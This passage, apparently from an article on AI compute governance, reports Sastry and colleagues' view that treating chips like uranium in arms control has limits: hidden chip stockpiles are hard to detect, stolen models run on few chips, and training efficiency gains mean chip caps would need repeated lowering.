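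But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them would be harder to detect. A country could also steal a finished model and run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. As companies find more efficient training methods, the same number of chips produces a more capable model, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any chip limit to keep capabilities from rising.
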